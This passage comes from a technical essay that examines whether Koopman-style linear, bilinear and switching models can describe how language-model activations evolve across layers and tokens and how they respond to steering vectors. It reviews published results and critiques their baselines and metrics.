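The fitted model's predictions for the worked example depend on which values of $x_1$ the data cover. If the recordings stay near $x_1 = 1$ and the pushes are balanced around zero, least squares gives $u$ a coefficient of about 1.8 in the equation for $x_1^2$. If the recordings are spread evenly on both sides of $x_1 = 0$, the coefficient is zero. The model then predicts that pushes never affect $x_2$, even though they have strong effects that cancel on average.

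The bilinear model multiplies the push by the current state, so it can include the term $1.8\,x_1 u$. It still leaves out $u^2$, which arises because time moves in steps. In continuous time, the rate of change of $x_1^2$ is $2x_1$ times the rate of change of $x_1$, and it contains $u$ only to the first power. Bruder, Fu and Vasudevan (2020), in *Advantages of Bilinear Koopman Realizations for the Modeling and Control of Systems*, use this to prove that every control-affine system has an exact bilinear model, although it may need infinitely many observables. A system is control-affine if its rate of change is a function of the state plus the push multiplied by another function of the state. For systems observed at intervals, Korda and Mezić note that bilinear predictions can become exact as the interval shrinks to zero. A language model's generation steps cannot be shortened, so the guarantee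 does not apply to it.

State-dependent input covers the remaining term by letting $B$ depend on both the state and the push. In the worked example, the entry of $B$ for $x_1^2$ is $1.8\,x_1 + u$. This form is exact whenever the undisturbed lifted model is exact and the functions involved are smooth. The difference between the pushed and unpushed next states is zero when $u = 0$, so it can be written as a matrix times $u$. However, the modeller has to learn a function instead of a few constant matrices, and a flexible enough function can fit almost any response.

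The table gives the change in $x_2$ after two steps. The linear-input model was fitted near $x_1 = 1$, and the bilinear model keeps only the term $1.8\,x_1 u$.

| | $x_1 = 1$, $u = 0.1$ | $x_1 = -1$, $u = 0.1$ | $x_1 = 1$, $u = 0.5$ | $x_1 = -1$, $u = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.19 | −0.17 | 1.15 | −0.65 |
| Linear input | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bilinear | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
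| State-dependent input | 0.19 | −0.17 | 1.15 | −0.65 |

The bilinear model gets the sign right in all four cases. Its error is $u^2$, so a push five times as strong produces an error 25 times as large.

Bilinear models of activations would be large. With 768 coordinates and no lifting, a model of one steering vector at varying strength needs one extra matrix of about 590,000 numbers. A model of pushes in every direction needs 768 such matrices, or about 453 million numbers. *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller bilinear model in a learned simulator for training robots and drones. It has a linear term for effects common to all states and restricts the bilinear term to low-rank matrices, which have far fewer free numbers. Its error analysis also shows that a strong push can turn shrinking errors into growing ones, because a constant push $u$ changes the matrix acting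 on the state from $A$ to $A + uN$.

A constant push is simpler to model. As Mezić and colleagues explain, fixing the input turns the system into one without inputs, which has its own Koopman operator. The set of these operators, one for each constant input, is the Koopman control family, the subject of *Modeling Nonlinear Control Systems via Koopman Control Family* (2023). With $u = 0.5$, the worked example has an exact linear model if the constant 1 is added to the observables, since $x_1^2$ becomes $0.81\,x_1^2 + 0.9\,x_1 + 0.25$. Similarly, a language model steered at a fixed strength could have its own linear model. The modeller would have to fit it to steered text, and it would not by itself predict the effect of a different strength.

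### When the linear-input form is exact

The linear-input form can be exact for some nonlinear systems. Shang, Haseli and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems*, identify which ones among systems that move in steps. Their result assumes mild technical conditions and that the original state can be read linearly from the lifted one. After a linear change of coordinates, the system must split into two parts. The first receives the push and responds linearly to it. The second generates all the nonlinearity and must not be influenced by the push or the first part.

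The worked example meets this requirement if the push acts on $x_2$, but not if it acts on $x_1$, because $x_1^2$ feeds into $x_2$. No nonlinear term depends on $x_2$, so a push of 0.5 raises it by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, from every starting state.

With infinitely many observables, an undisturbed system always has an exact linear model, but a system with inputs may still have no exact linear-input model. Shang and colleagues also prove that, if no exact model exists, linear-input models cannot approximate the system to arbitrary accuracy.

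Heeg and Worthmann (2026) reach a stricter conclusion for continuous time in *Limitations of LTI Koopman Modeling for Nonlinear Control Systems*. If pushes can influence the state in every direction, directly or through the system's own motion, and the observables include the state's coordinates, an exact linear-input model exists only when the original system is already linear apart from a constant, in which case lifting gains nothing. They trace the error to observables that curve along the direction of the push, as $x_1^2$ does along $x_1$. *Differential Geometric Conditions for Koopman Linearizability of Control-Affine Systems* (2026) derives related conditions that a modeller can check from a system's equations.

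Steering does not have the structure that Shang and colleagues require. A vector added at one layer passes through the nonlinear attention and MLP computations of every later layer, and the results affect later tokens through attention. A linear-input model of steering can therefore only be an approximation, and its accuracy has to be measured.

### How the forms compare in practice

An inexact linear-input model can still predict much better than ordinary linearisation. Korda and Mezić tested one on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation, with a push added to one coordinate. They fitted 102 observables to 200 trajectories with random pushes, then predicted the response to a square wave from 100 new starting states. The average error was 24.4 per cent of the size of the true signal. Linearising the equations at the origin gave 912.5 per cent, and linearising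 at each starting state gave about 2,830 per cent.

They also modelled an electric motor in which the push multiplies the state. The lifted model's error over one second was 32.3 per cent, against 135.5 per cent for local linearisation. But controllers built on the two models followed a target speed almost equally well. Both used model predictive control, which plans a sequence of pushes over a short period, applies only the first, then measures the system again and makes a new plan. Measuring this often can correct for an inaccurate model. The controller using local linearisation failed only when the researchers also limited the motor's speed, which made the model's poor long-range predictions matter. A fixed steering vector is not corrected in this way, so its effect would have to be predictable in advance.

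Bruder and colleagues found a case in which the linear-input model was not good enough even with repeated measurement. They simulated a three-link robot arm, with joint torques as the pushes and link positions as the state. Raising the number of basis functions from 10 to 927 barely improved the linear-input model, while the bilinear model improved steadily as its basis grew from 28 to 336 functions. When predictive controllers used the models to trace the letter M, the linear-input model's average error was more than 15 times that of the bilinear and fully nonlinear models. A likely reason is that the same torque moves the hand in different directions depending on the arm's posture. In the Van der Pol oscillator, by contrast, the push acts directly on the same coordinate in every state, and adding observables reduced the error, though not every time.

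Bilinear models help on some systems more than others. In the tutorial by Mezić and colleagues, the bilinear form halved the median error on a pushed Duffing oscillator, from 1.06 to 0.52. On a motor that responded to a complicated nonlinear function of the push, the error was almost the same for linear input (0.276) and bilinear (0.272), while models that also used nonlinear functions of the push reduced it to about 0.01. On the Duffing oscillator, though, a more flexible model that multiplied every observable by every function of the push had a median error of 0.55, close to the bilinear model's, and a worst error of 2.98, well above the bilinear model's 1.62. Restricting those products to six of the 15 observables lowered the worst error to 1.05.

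### What this predicts for a steering vector

Let $y$ be some measured result of steering, such as the logit difference several tokens later, and let $h$ stand for the state of the language model when steering begins. If $y$ depends smoothly on the strength $c$, then for small $c$

$$y(c) - y(0) \approx c\,a(h) + c^2\,b(h).$$

Here $a(h)$ is the slope of the response at $c = 0$ and $b(h)$ describes its curvature. A linear-input model whose observables include $y$ makes $a$ the same for every state and sets $b$ to zero. Under one brief push, a bilinear model lets $a$ vary with the lifted state.

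In a region where the response is nearly linear, $a(h)$ hardly changes, so a steering vector of a given strength should have nearly the same effect at every $h$ there, and that effect should be proportional to its strength. In the worked example, the effect of a push of 0.1 stays within 20 per cent of 0.18 when $x_1$ is between about 0.75 and 1.14. A steering vector tested only on similar prompts could look reliable for the same reason.

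Outside such a region, the effect depends on the state and may have the opposite sign. Increasing the strength $c$ would not correct this while $c$ is small, because doubling $c$ doubles every effect, including those in the wrong direction. Two prompts that produce similar text without steering could also respond to steering in opposite ways, like the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

The error of a proportional prediction should grow with strength, at first roughly as $c^2$. Rescaling activations before each attention and MLP computation also limits the effect of increasing the strength. In the earlier example, a steering vector a tenth as long as the activation turned it by about 6 degrees. A proportional rule would predict turns of 57 degrees at strength 10 and 114 degrees at strength 20. The actual turns are 45 and 63 degrees, and no strength can turn the activation by more than 90 degrees.

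The effects of steering at several steps should not simply add up. In the worked example, pushes of 0.5 at each of the first two steps change $x_2$ after three steps by 0.45 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra amount is the product term $1.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$.

All these predictions assume that the steered and unsteered runs continue with the same tokens. Once steering changes a token, the two runs have different texts, and the smooth formula may no longer apply.

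### Which predictions are specific to Koopman theory

Any smooth nonlinear function has constant effects in a small region, varying effects elsewhere, and errors that grow with steering strength. A single nonlinear layer could produce all three within one generation step, without any regular dynamics across tokens. Uneven steering is therefore evidence against a linear-input model that includes the measured quantity, but not evidence for a bilinear or state-dependent Koopman model.

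If the lifted model is accurate, then after steering stops, the difference between the steered and unsteered lifted states should evolve under the same matrix $A$ that describes unsteered text. In the worked example, the effects from $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$ differ in sign and size, but both follow the pattern 1, 1.31, 1.3111, 1.19 relative to their first value. In a larger system, different prompts could produce different patterns, but all of them would have to combine the decay rates and oscillations given by the eigenvalues of $A$. Curvature at one layer does not imply any particular pattern over time.

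The same fitted matrices should also predict responses for prompts, strengths and delays that were not used in the fit. A useful baseline is a separate regression for each delay, which predicts the effect of steering directly from the activation when steering is applied. These regressions can learn that some prompts respond the wrong way without modelling any dynamics. If they predict as well as the Koopman model at every delay, including delays absent from the Koopman model's training data, the linear dynamics add no predictive accuracy.

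## How close to linear is the path of an activation through the layers?

Most studies of linearity in language models follow one token through the layers within a single generation step. They treat depth as time, so a snapshot pair consists of the token's activation after one layer and its activation after the next. Some of these studies report that a matrix accounts for about 99 per cent of the step between layers. The strength of this evidence for linearity depends on how a study scores its predictions and how many layers and inputs share the same matrix.

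### Why neighbouring layers score so highly

In the best-known early report, *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) examined GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they collected the activations of many tokens, subtracted the mean and scaled both sets to the same overall size. They then found the matrix that best maps the lower layer's activations to the upper layer's. Their linearity score, which is one minus the remaining squared error, was near 0.99.

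Much of that score comes from the residual stream. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the vector each layer adds is short compared with the existing activation. Suppose a layer added a random vector that was a tenth as long as the activation and unrelated to it. No matrix could predict the added vector, but a matrix that copied the activation and rescaled it slightly would still score 0.99. When the researchers subtracted the earlier activation and scored only what the layer had added, linearity dropped markedly. They also found rare tokens with very large errors at some layers, which an average hides.

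Training also changes the score, which fell gradually during pretraining in every model tracked and rose again during fine-tuning on specific tasks.

### One matrix for a whole exam subject

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, set a harder test by fitting one matrix to all the layers, although each layer has its own weights. Razzhigaev's group had fitted a separate matrix to each pair of layers. Kayal and Dashti tested seven base models (models without instruction training) from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

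Each subject has its own matrix. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers, 100 questions per subject give 3,600 snapshot pairs. DMD then finds a matrix of rank 100, which can use only 100 directions of the activation. To score a prediction, Kayal and Dashti divide the length of the error by the length of the true activation. If this relative error is $e$, the variance explained is $1 - e^2$. Averaged over the 57 subjects, it varies greatly with depth:

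| Transition in Qwen2.5-3B | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Lookup-table vector to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to layer 36 | 0.73 |

A score of −0.04 is slightly worse than predicting a vector of zeros. The mean relative error over all layers is 0.184, and converting the table's scores back into relative errors shows that the four poor transitions contribute nearly half of it. The other models have a similar profile, and the median variance explained is between 0.987 and 0.998 in all seven models.

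The interior figure of 0.99 corresponds to a relative error of 10 per cent. Kayal and Dashti also tested the assumption that the activation does not change from one layer to the next. On five randomly chosen subjects, this assumption had a mean error of 0.245, and the fitted matrix reduced it by 22 per cent, to 0.190. These errors correspond to 0.94 and 0.96 of variance explained, so even assuming no change scores very high on the measure used for the headline number.

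Even the 22 per cent improvement may come partly from growth in the activations' length rather than a transformation of their content. Activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer, and a matrix can capture this by multiplying everything by a number slightly above 1. Testing a guess that keeps the activation's direction and rescales its length would show how much of the improvement comes from growth alone. On the other hand, the matrix beats the guess of no change despite using only 100 directions, while that guess copies all 2,048 coordinates.

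The formula also uses zero as its baseline, whereas the usual definition of variance explained uses the average activation. If a fixed component shared by all activations at some layer made up 95 per cent of their squared length, a model that predicted only this component would score 0.95, even though its prediction would be the same for every question.

Kayal and Dashti measure only one-step error, so errors never compound. In a free-running test, each prediction would be the input to the next, and errors would accumulate. Suppose activations have constant length, each of thirty successive steps adds an error a tenth that long, and the matrix neither stretches nor shrinks the errors. If the errors' directions were unrelated, they would add up to about 55 per cent of an activation's length. If they all pointed the same way, the total would be three times that length. A linear model could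 therefore predict layer 33 poorly from layer 3 even though each step through the interior layers is nearly linear.

Kayal and Dashti also report no test of the fits' predictions on questions left out of the fitting. The low rank limits overfitting, but the 3,600 pairs come from only 100 questions. A split-half comparison gives indirect evidence that the fits capture more than noise. They split each subject's questions in half, fitted a matrix to each half and compared the subspaces spanned by the 50 strongest modes. For 97 per cent of subjects, the closest match to one half was the other half of the same subject, against about 2 per cent by chance. The subspaces also group related subjects together. This need not mean that the layers treat chemistry differently from law, because the questions occupy different regions of activation space. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that averaging each subject's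 activations might reveal the same groups.

### Are the first and last layers really nonlinear?

Kayal and Dashti attribute the poor fit at both ends of the network to nonlinearity. But a shared matrix would also fit badly at a transition that was perfectly linear but unlike the others, because least squares mostly fits the many similar transitions in the middle. The first transition supplies only one pair in 36. Fitting a separate matrix to it would distinguish the two explanations.

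*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) comes close to this by replacing the MLP at one layer with its best linear approximation, leaving attention unchanged, and measuring the effect on the model's perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so an increase means the replacement made the model's predictions worse. Balogh fitted each approximation to 10,000 tokens and tested it on others.

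In Pythia-2.8B, a 32-layer research model, replacing the first layer's MLP with a linear map specific to that layer raised perplexity by 513 per cent. Replacing any one of the MLPs from layer 7 to layer 15 in the same way raised it by less than 4 per cent. The first layer of that model is therefore strongly nonlinear, but the pattern doesn't hold in every model. In Pythia-410M, the largest increase among the six layers tested was 28.6 per cent, at layer 6. In GPT-2 Large, no layer's replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7 per cent.

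A small average increase in prediction error also hides variation between tokens. Balogh calculated how much the linear replacement worsened each prediction in GPT-2 Medium. Most predictions hardly changed, but a small minority got much worse. Knowing the token did not help to identify that minority, because a token that needed the nonlinear MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles was hardly more likely than others to need it in another set. Context mattered more, but even a classifier given the full activation did only slightly better than chance. A shared linear map can therefore work well on average but fail on inputs that are hard to recognise in advance.

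### Does lifting help between layers?

Kayal and Dashti's matrix acts on raw activations. They also tried a lifted model based on a Gaussian kernel, in which each observable measures how close an activation is to one of the recorded activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its most important setting is the bandwidth, the distance over which this similarity fades. They tried five bandwidths, each with and without rescaling the data first. The best of the ten versions had a mean one-step error of 0.64, worse than both the unlifted matrix (0.190) and a guess of no change (0.245). The worst had an error of 11.83, nearly twelve times the length of the activation.

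These results are better evidence about the Gaussian kernel than about lifting in general. If a dictionary includes the activation's own coordinates, least squares can set the coefficients of all the other observables to zero. Without limits on rank or other constraints, such a model therefore fits its training data at least as well as the plain matrix does. The Gaussian kernel's observables do not include the coordinates, so the model has to reconstruct 2,048 numbers from similarities. With a wide bandwidth, all the similarities are close to 1 and the calculation has to invert a nearly singular matrix, so the error of 11.83 looks like numerical breakdown.

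The experiment therefore leaves open whether a better lift would improve on the plain matrix. A fairer comparison would keep the original coordinates, add nonlinear observables and test both models on new questions. A better lift would have little room to improve the fit in the middle layers, where the relative error is already between 5 and 15 per cent, and the most room in the bottom layers.

Lifting has made a large difference in much smaller networks. In *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2026) replaced nonlinear layers in trained classifiers with DMD models that used delay coordinates. On Yin-Yang, a toy problem with points in the plane, the altered network reached up to 97.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.4 for the original. On the MNIST handwritten digits it reached 95.8 per cent, compared with 97.2.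 In their 2024 version of the paper, accuracy was only 28 per cent without delay coordinates. Accuracy also depended on which layer was replaced, and was 75.8 per cent after one replacement.

A learned lift can span several layers at once. In *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, Aswani and Jabari (2026) trained a Koopman autoencoder with 800 observables to predict a digit classifier's next-to-last layer from its first. When the classifier's final layer used these predictions, accuracy fell only from 99.0 to 98.5 per cent. The researchers then edited the autoencoder's matrix to make the network confuse one chosen digit with another, which reduced accuracy on the chosen digit to zero. The same kind of edit worked less well on the Yin-Yang dataset, where accuracy on the chosen class fell to 63–85 per cent. Aswani and Jabari attribute the difference to how tightly the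 network clusters the activations of each class.

These classifiers have no attention and generate no text. Their accuracy can also stay high when the activations are inaccurate, because an activation yields the right answer as long as it falls in the right cluster. In a language model, a similar error would change the probabilities of thousands of tokens.

### A map for one input and a map for many

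"Linear" has at least three meanings in this literature, and only one of them directly concerns the effect of a small push. The function $f(x) = x^2$ is enough to show the difference. Near $x = 3$, one can describe it by three straight lines:

- The **tangent** has the function's slope at that point, which is 6. For a function of many variables, the matrix of slopes is the Jacobian.
- The **frozen map** treats $x^2$ as $x \cdot x$ and holds the first factor at 3, which gives $3x$.
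- The **shared map** is the best single multiple of $x$ for several inputs. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, least squares gives $2.57x$.

| | Value at 3 | Value at 3.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 9 | 9.61 | 0.61 |
| Tangent | 9 | 9.60 | 0.60 |
| Frozen map | 9 | 9.30 | 0.30 |
| Shared map | 7.71 | 7.97 | 0.26 |

The frozen map reproduces the value at 3 exactly, but its estimate of the effect of a push is off by half. The tangent predicts the effect of the small push well, but its slope changes from input to input. The shared map can be used for all three inputs, though only as an approximation.

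Golden applied the frozen construction to whole language models. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, starts from the observation that each nonlinear operation multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input. Normalisation divides the activation by a measure of its size, attention multiplies the values by weights, and the MLP multiplies a linear term by a gate. Golden records the divisors, weights and gates for one input text and holds them fixed. The rest of the computation is linear, and the final activation $y$ becomes a sum with one matrix per input token:

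$$y = \sum_i J_i(x_1, \dots, x_n)\, x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is token $i$'s vector in the embedding table, and $J_i$ is what Golden calls the detached Jacobian. In the journal version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), the sum reproduces the model's output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models.

Exactness alone is a weak result, since for any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps the input to the output. The contents of these particular matrices are more interesting. A few directions dominate each matrix, and when Golden translated these directions into tokens for the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the tokens included "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

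The matrices do not predict the effect of changing the text. According to Golden, each matrix is valid only at the input that produced it, would be extremely different a short distance away, and has to be recomputed for every text. In a pilot experiment, Golden reused the matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to steer the model on unrelated prompts. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B described the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix carried the concept from its original text into the new one. If the same linear map applied to both texts, reusing it would have reproduced what the layer normally does with the new text.

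Tangent maps may be more alike across inputs than frozen ones. In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025) computed layer Jacobians in more than 30 models, leaving out the part that copies the activation to the next layer. The directions these Jacobians amplify most tended to agree across tokens and across layers, though the agreement across layers was absent before training. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026), which presents a controller that reuses one Jacobian per layer, also reports high correlations between Jacobians at different activations of the same layer. These Jacobians include the copying part, which raises the correlation because it is identical for every input.

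If the Jacobians were the same for all inputs, a weak push would have the same effect on every input, so steering at low strength would be reliable. Partial agreement between the Jacobians is a much weaker guarantee, because a push at layer 10 of a 36-layer model passes through 26 more of them, and small differences from one input to another can compound.

### Predicting the effect of a small push

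A direct test of the tangent picture is to push an activation and compare the result with a prediction. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, did this with GPT-2 models of three sizes. For a given prompt $p$, they follow the last token and hold all the earlier ones fixed. Because attention is causal, this is no approximation within one generation step. If $\delta_\ell$ is the deviation from the unpushed activation at layer $\ell$, $v_\ell$ a concept direction and $u_\ell$ the strength of the push, then

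$$\delta_{\ell+1} \approx A_\ell(p)\,(\delta_\ell + u_\ell v_\ell),$$

where $A_\ell(p)$ is the Jacobian of the next layer for that prompt.

The full Jacobians are large, so Nettasinghe and Joseph keep only 32 directions at each layer. The first is the concept direction, and the other 31 are directions into which earlier pushes tend to spread. They multiply the resulting small matrices from layer to layer to predict how much a push at any layer will change a concept score at the top of the network. They then applied small positive and negative pushes to the real model and measured the change on ten classification tasks, including sentiment and toxicity.

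The average Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured effects, compared layer by layer, was 0.68 in GPT-2, 0.74 in GPT-2-medium and 0.997 in GPT-2-large. Rank correlations rose similarly, from 0.77 to 0.81 to 0.995. In the largest model, 32 numbers out of 1,280 were therefore enough to predict at which layers a push has the most effect.

This is a stronger result than a good one-step fit, because each prediction has to track the push through all the remaining layers. But the main test used pushes of length 0.1, and every smooth function is nearly linear for small enough changes, so the informative part is that so few directions suffice. Nettasinghe and Joseph also subtract the effect of a negative push from that of a positive one. In the formula introduced earlier, the effect of a push of strength $c$ is about $c\,a(h) + c^2\,b(h)$, so the subtraction cancels the curvature term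 $b(h)$ and the test measures only the slope.

The comparison also averages the predictions over one set of prompts and the measurements over another. The two averages could match perfectly even if a vector had the intended effect on most prompts and the opposite effect on some. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that were all half the true size would still have a correlation of 1 with the measurements.

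The surrogate was useful for distributing a push over several layers. To produce the same change in GPT-2-large, the surrogate's distribution usually needed between a fifth and a half of the energy (the sum of the squared strengths) of an equal push at every layer. The researchers found the overall strength by trial on the real model, so this experiment tests the predicted distribution, not the predicted size of the effect.

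The trend with model size is based on three models from one family. Most of the improvement occurs between the medium and large models, and some tasks do not follow the trend. Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that wider networks may respond more stably to small changes, but they do not test this explanation. The trend may not hold in other families, since Balogh found that linear replacements generally degrade Pythia models more than GPT-2 models. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe their surrogate as deliberately local and do not present it as a general law of how transformers compute.

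### Why this does not carry over to generated tokens

These linear maps all describe how an activation changes from layer to layer, not from one token to the next. In Kayal and Dashti's data, both members of every snapshot pair come from the same generation step. Applying their matrix twice moves the prediction up two layers, and an eigenvalue of 0.9 would mean that a component shrinks by a tenth per layer. The predictions end at the last layer, and the next token starts again from its own lookup-table vector. Skifstad and colleagues' controller also plans over layers and doesn't include later generation steps.

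Even a network whose layers were exactly linear could respond nonlinearly from one token to the next. For example, a model might have two tokens, A and B, with lookup-table values of +1 and −1. Its layers multiply the value by −0.2, and it then writes A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. After A, the result is −0.2, so the model writes B, and the next result is +0.2. Pushing the first result up by 0.1 changes it to −0.1, but the model still writes B, so the next result is unchanged. A push of 0.3 changes the first result to +0.1, so the model writes A instead, and the next result falls by 0.4, from +0.2 to −0.2. Doubling the push to 0.6 has no further effect on the next result.

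In real models, each new token brings new attention weights, so the linear description valid at one step does not apply at the next, even though the earlier text stays the same. In Golden's example, Llama 3.2 3B is given only a start-of-text marker and generates "The 201" in three steps. The marker's lookup-table vector stays the same, but the matrix that multiplies it is different at every step.

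## Can a linear model predict how activations change from one token to the next?

The best-documented linear model fitted to generated text predicts activations from one sentence to the next, and it explains about half of the variance in the next activation. Evidence for single tokens is weaker. Researchers have described the shape of token-level trajectories, classified texts by how well a fitted matrix predicts them, and used a matrix's eigenvalues as a training signal. They have rarely tested linear models on real token-level activations by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, and none of the results below comes from such a test.

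### How much one activation resembles the next

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) recorded the final-layer activation at every token as Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters generated more than 25,000 answers to problems in law, science, code and mathematics. The cosine between one change in activation, $h_{t+1} - h_t$, and the next is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It averaged between −0.40 and −0.42 in every subject and both models. Anderson suggests that the activations oscillate because attention and the MLPs push them in opposite directions.

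A simpler explanation is that two successive moves share an activation, which enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. If activations were independent draws around a fixed average, with variance $\sigma^2$, the inner product of successive moves would average $-\sigma^2$ and their squared lengths $2\sigma^2$, so the cosine would be about −0.5. Dice rolls zigzag in the same way, because the roll after a six is usually lower. Attention and the MLPs alternate from layer to layer within one generation step, which gives no obvious reason for activations to alternate from token to token.

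A cosine of −0.4 rather than −0.5 allows for a little continuity from one token to the next. Suppose each activation, measured from the average, equals $a$ times the previous one plus independent noise. The cosine is then $-(1-a)/2$, so −0.4 gives $a = 0.2$, and a linear rule would explain $a^2$, or 4 per cent, of the variance. This estimate covers only the part of the activation that changes within a text. A component that stays constant cancels out when one activation is subtracted from the next, so it could be large and perfectly predictable without affecting the cosine.

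The same arithmetic applies to *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026), which studied GPT-2-small on about 10,000 words of human-written stories, with one word as a step. Barenholtz fitted a straight line to the activations at the three preceding words and measured the absolute cosine between its direction and each move that followed. At layer 6 the value was 0.44 for the next move, 0.10 for the one after it and 0.08 from then on. Barenholtz interprets the first value as short-range continuity. But the activation at the last fitted word enters the line's direction with a plus sign and the next move with a minus sign. Because of this overlap, even unrelated activations would give an absolute cosine of 0.5 for the next move and almost zero for later ones. With a line through five words, unrelated activations would give 0.45 for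 the next move, and Barenholtz measured 0.39.

At the final layer, the match was 0.61 for the next move and 0.54 for each of the three after it. This could reflect lasting directional structure, or it could mean that a few directions dominate the movement at that layer, since random directions in three-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of 0.5.

These results affect the choice of baseline. Predicting no change is hard to beat between layers but may be easy to beat between tokens. If activations at different tokens are unrelated, repeating the last one gives twice the squared error of predicting the average, and extending a line fitted to the last three gives 3.3 times the squared error of predicting the average.

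Some evidence points to a persistent component. *Priors in Time* (2025) projects each activation onto the space spanned by the activations of earlier tokens in the same text. With 500 earlier tokens, that space contains up to 80 per cent of the variance. Calculating the projection requires the activation itself, so this result is not a forecast. Some of the overlap would also arise by chance. In 768 dimensions, the span of 500 random vectors contains on average 65 per cent of the squared length of another random vector, though in 4,096 dimensions the figure is only 12 per cent. The study also finds that activations occupy more dimensions as a text goes on, so a matrix fitted to early tokens may not suit later ones.

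*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) attributes the correlations between activations over time to persistent latent variables, which are hidden properties shared by many tokens of a text. On this account, neighbouring activations are similar because they reflect the same property. A linear rule could then predict activations well on unsteered text but fail to predict how changing one activation affects the next. The paper also finds that an activation contains information about the next token, which accounted for between 6 and 31 per cent of the variance at every fourth position in its sequences. This would also help a linear rule, since the next residual stream starts from that token's lookup-table vector.

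Averaging activations over tokens seems to bring out what the activations share. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026), Qwen3-14B wrote 128 tokens about each of 1,024 image captions. The researchers checked whether captions of similar-looking images had similar final-layer activations. The match was closer for the average over all generated tokens than for the activation at any single token. They did not measure predictability, but the result is a reason to try delay coordinates, which combine several recent activations, before concluding that a linear model fails.

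### One matrix for every sentence

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, treat each sentence as one step. They recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence while eight models, from Gemma-2B to Llama-2-70B, reasoned through benchmark questions. This gave about 40,000 steps from about 9,800 texts. They left out steps in which the activation hardly moved, which they took to be mostly minor variation.

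Their first model was a single linear rule for all the data,

$$h_{t+1} \approx A h_t + c,$$

fitted by least squares with a penalty on large entries of $A$. Its $R^2$ was about 0.51. An $R^2$ of 0 means predicting no better than the average activation, and 1 means predicting perfectly.

Carson and Reisizadeh then looked at the errors. If one linear rule with random noise described the data, the errors should form a single cluster. Instead, the distribution of error sizes had several separate peaks, and neither of the two standard noise distributions the researchers tried fit the errors. They concluded that reasoning passes through distinct phases, each with its own dynamics.

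Pooling the data could also have produced the peaks. The eight models have different weights and activations of different sizes, and the benchmarks range from arithmetic to common sense. Errors from two models could form two clusters even if each model perfectly followed a single linear rule of its own. Fitting one matrix per model and checking whether the peaks remain would distinguish between the explanations.

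### Four matrices and a hidden switch

Carson and Reisizadeh's second model is a switching linear dynamical system. At each step the text is in one of four hidden regimes, each with its own linear rule. They chose four regimes using standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity.

The rules act on a compressed activation. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, showed that 40 directions hold about half of the variance. Let $V$ be the matrix with these directions as its columns, so that $y_t = V^\top h_t$ is a list of 40 numbers. A text in regime $i$ moves to regime $j$ at the next step with a fixed probability $T_{ij}$. While regime $i$ is active, the activation changes by

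$$h_{t+1} - h_t = V\left(M_i\, y_t + b_i\right) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Each regime has its own 40-by-40 matrix $M$, offset $b$ and level of random noise $\varepsilon$. The matrix and offset together contain 1,640 numbers, compared with more than four million in a full matrix for an activation of 2,048 numbers. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how probable each regime is at each step and refitting each regime's rule by least squares, weighting the steps by those probabilities.

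To predict the next activation, the model averages the four rules, weighted by the probability $\gamma_{t,j}$ that regime $j$ is active:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = h_t + V\sum_{j=1}^{4}\gamma_{t,j}\left(M_j\, y_t + b_j\right).$$

On texts left out of the fit, Carson and Reisizadeh give an $R^2$ of about 0.68 in their main results and 0.74 in a comparison with simpler versions, without explaining the difference. The comparison gives these one-step scores:

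| Version | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 directions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, full activation | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 directions | 0.58 |
| One linear regression, full activation | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, constant offsets only | 0.35 |

They report no score for a baseline that predicts no change from one token to the next. The most similar model they test is the version with constant offsets, which copies the last activation and adds a fixed vector for each regime. Its low score suggests that the matrices capture something beyond the tendency of activations to stay the same.

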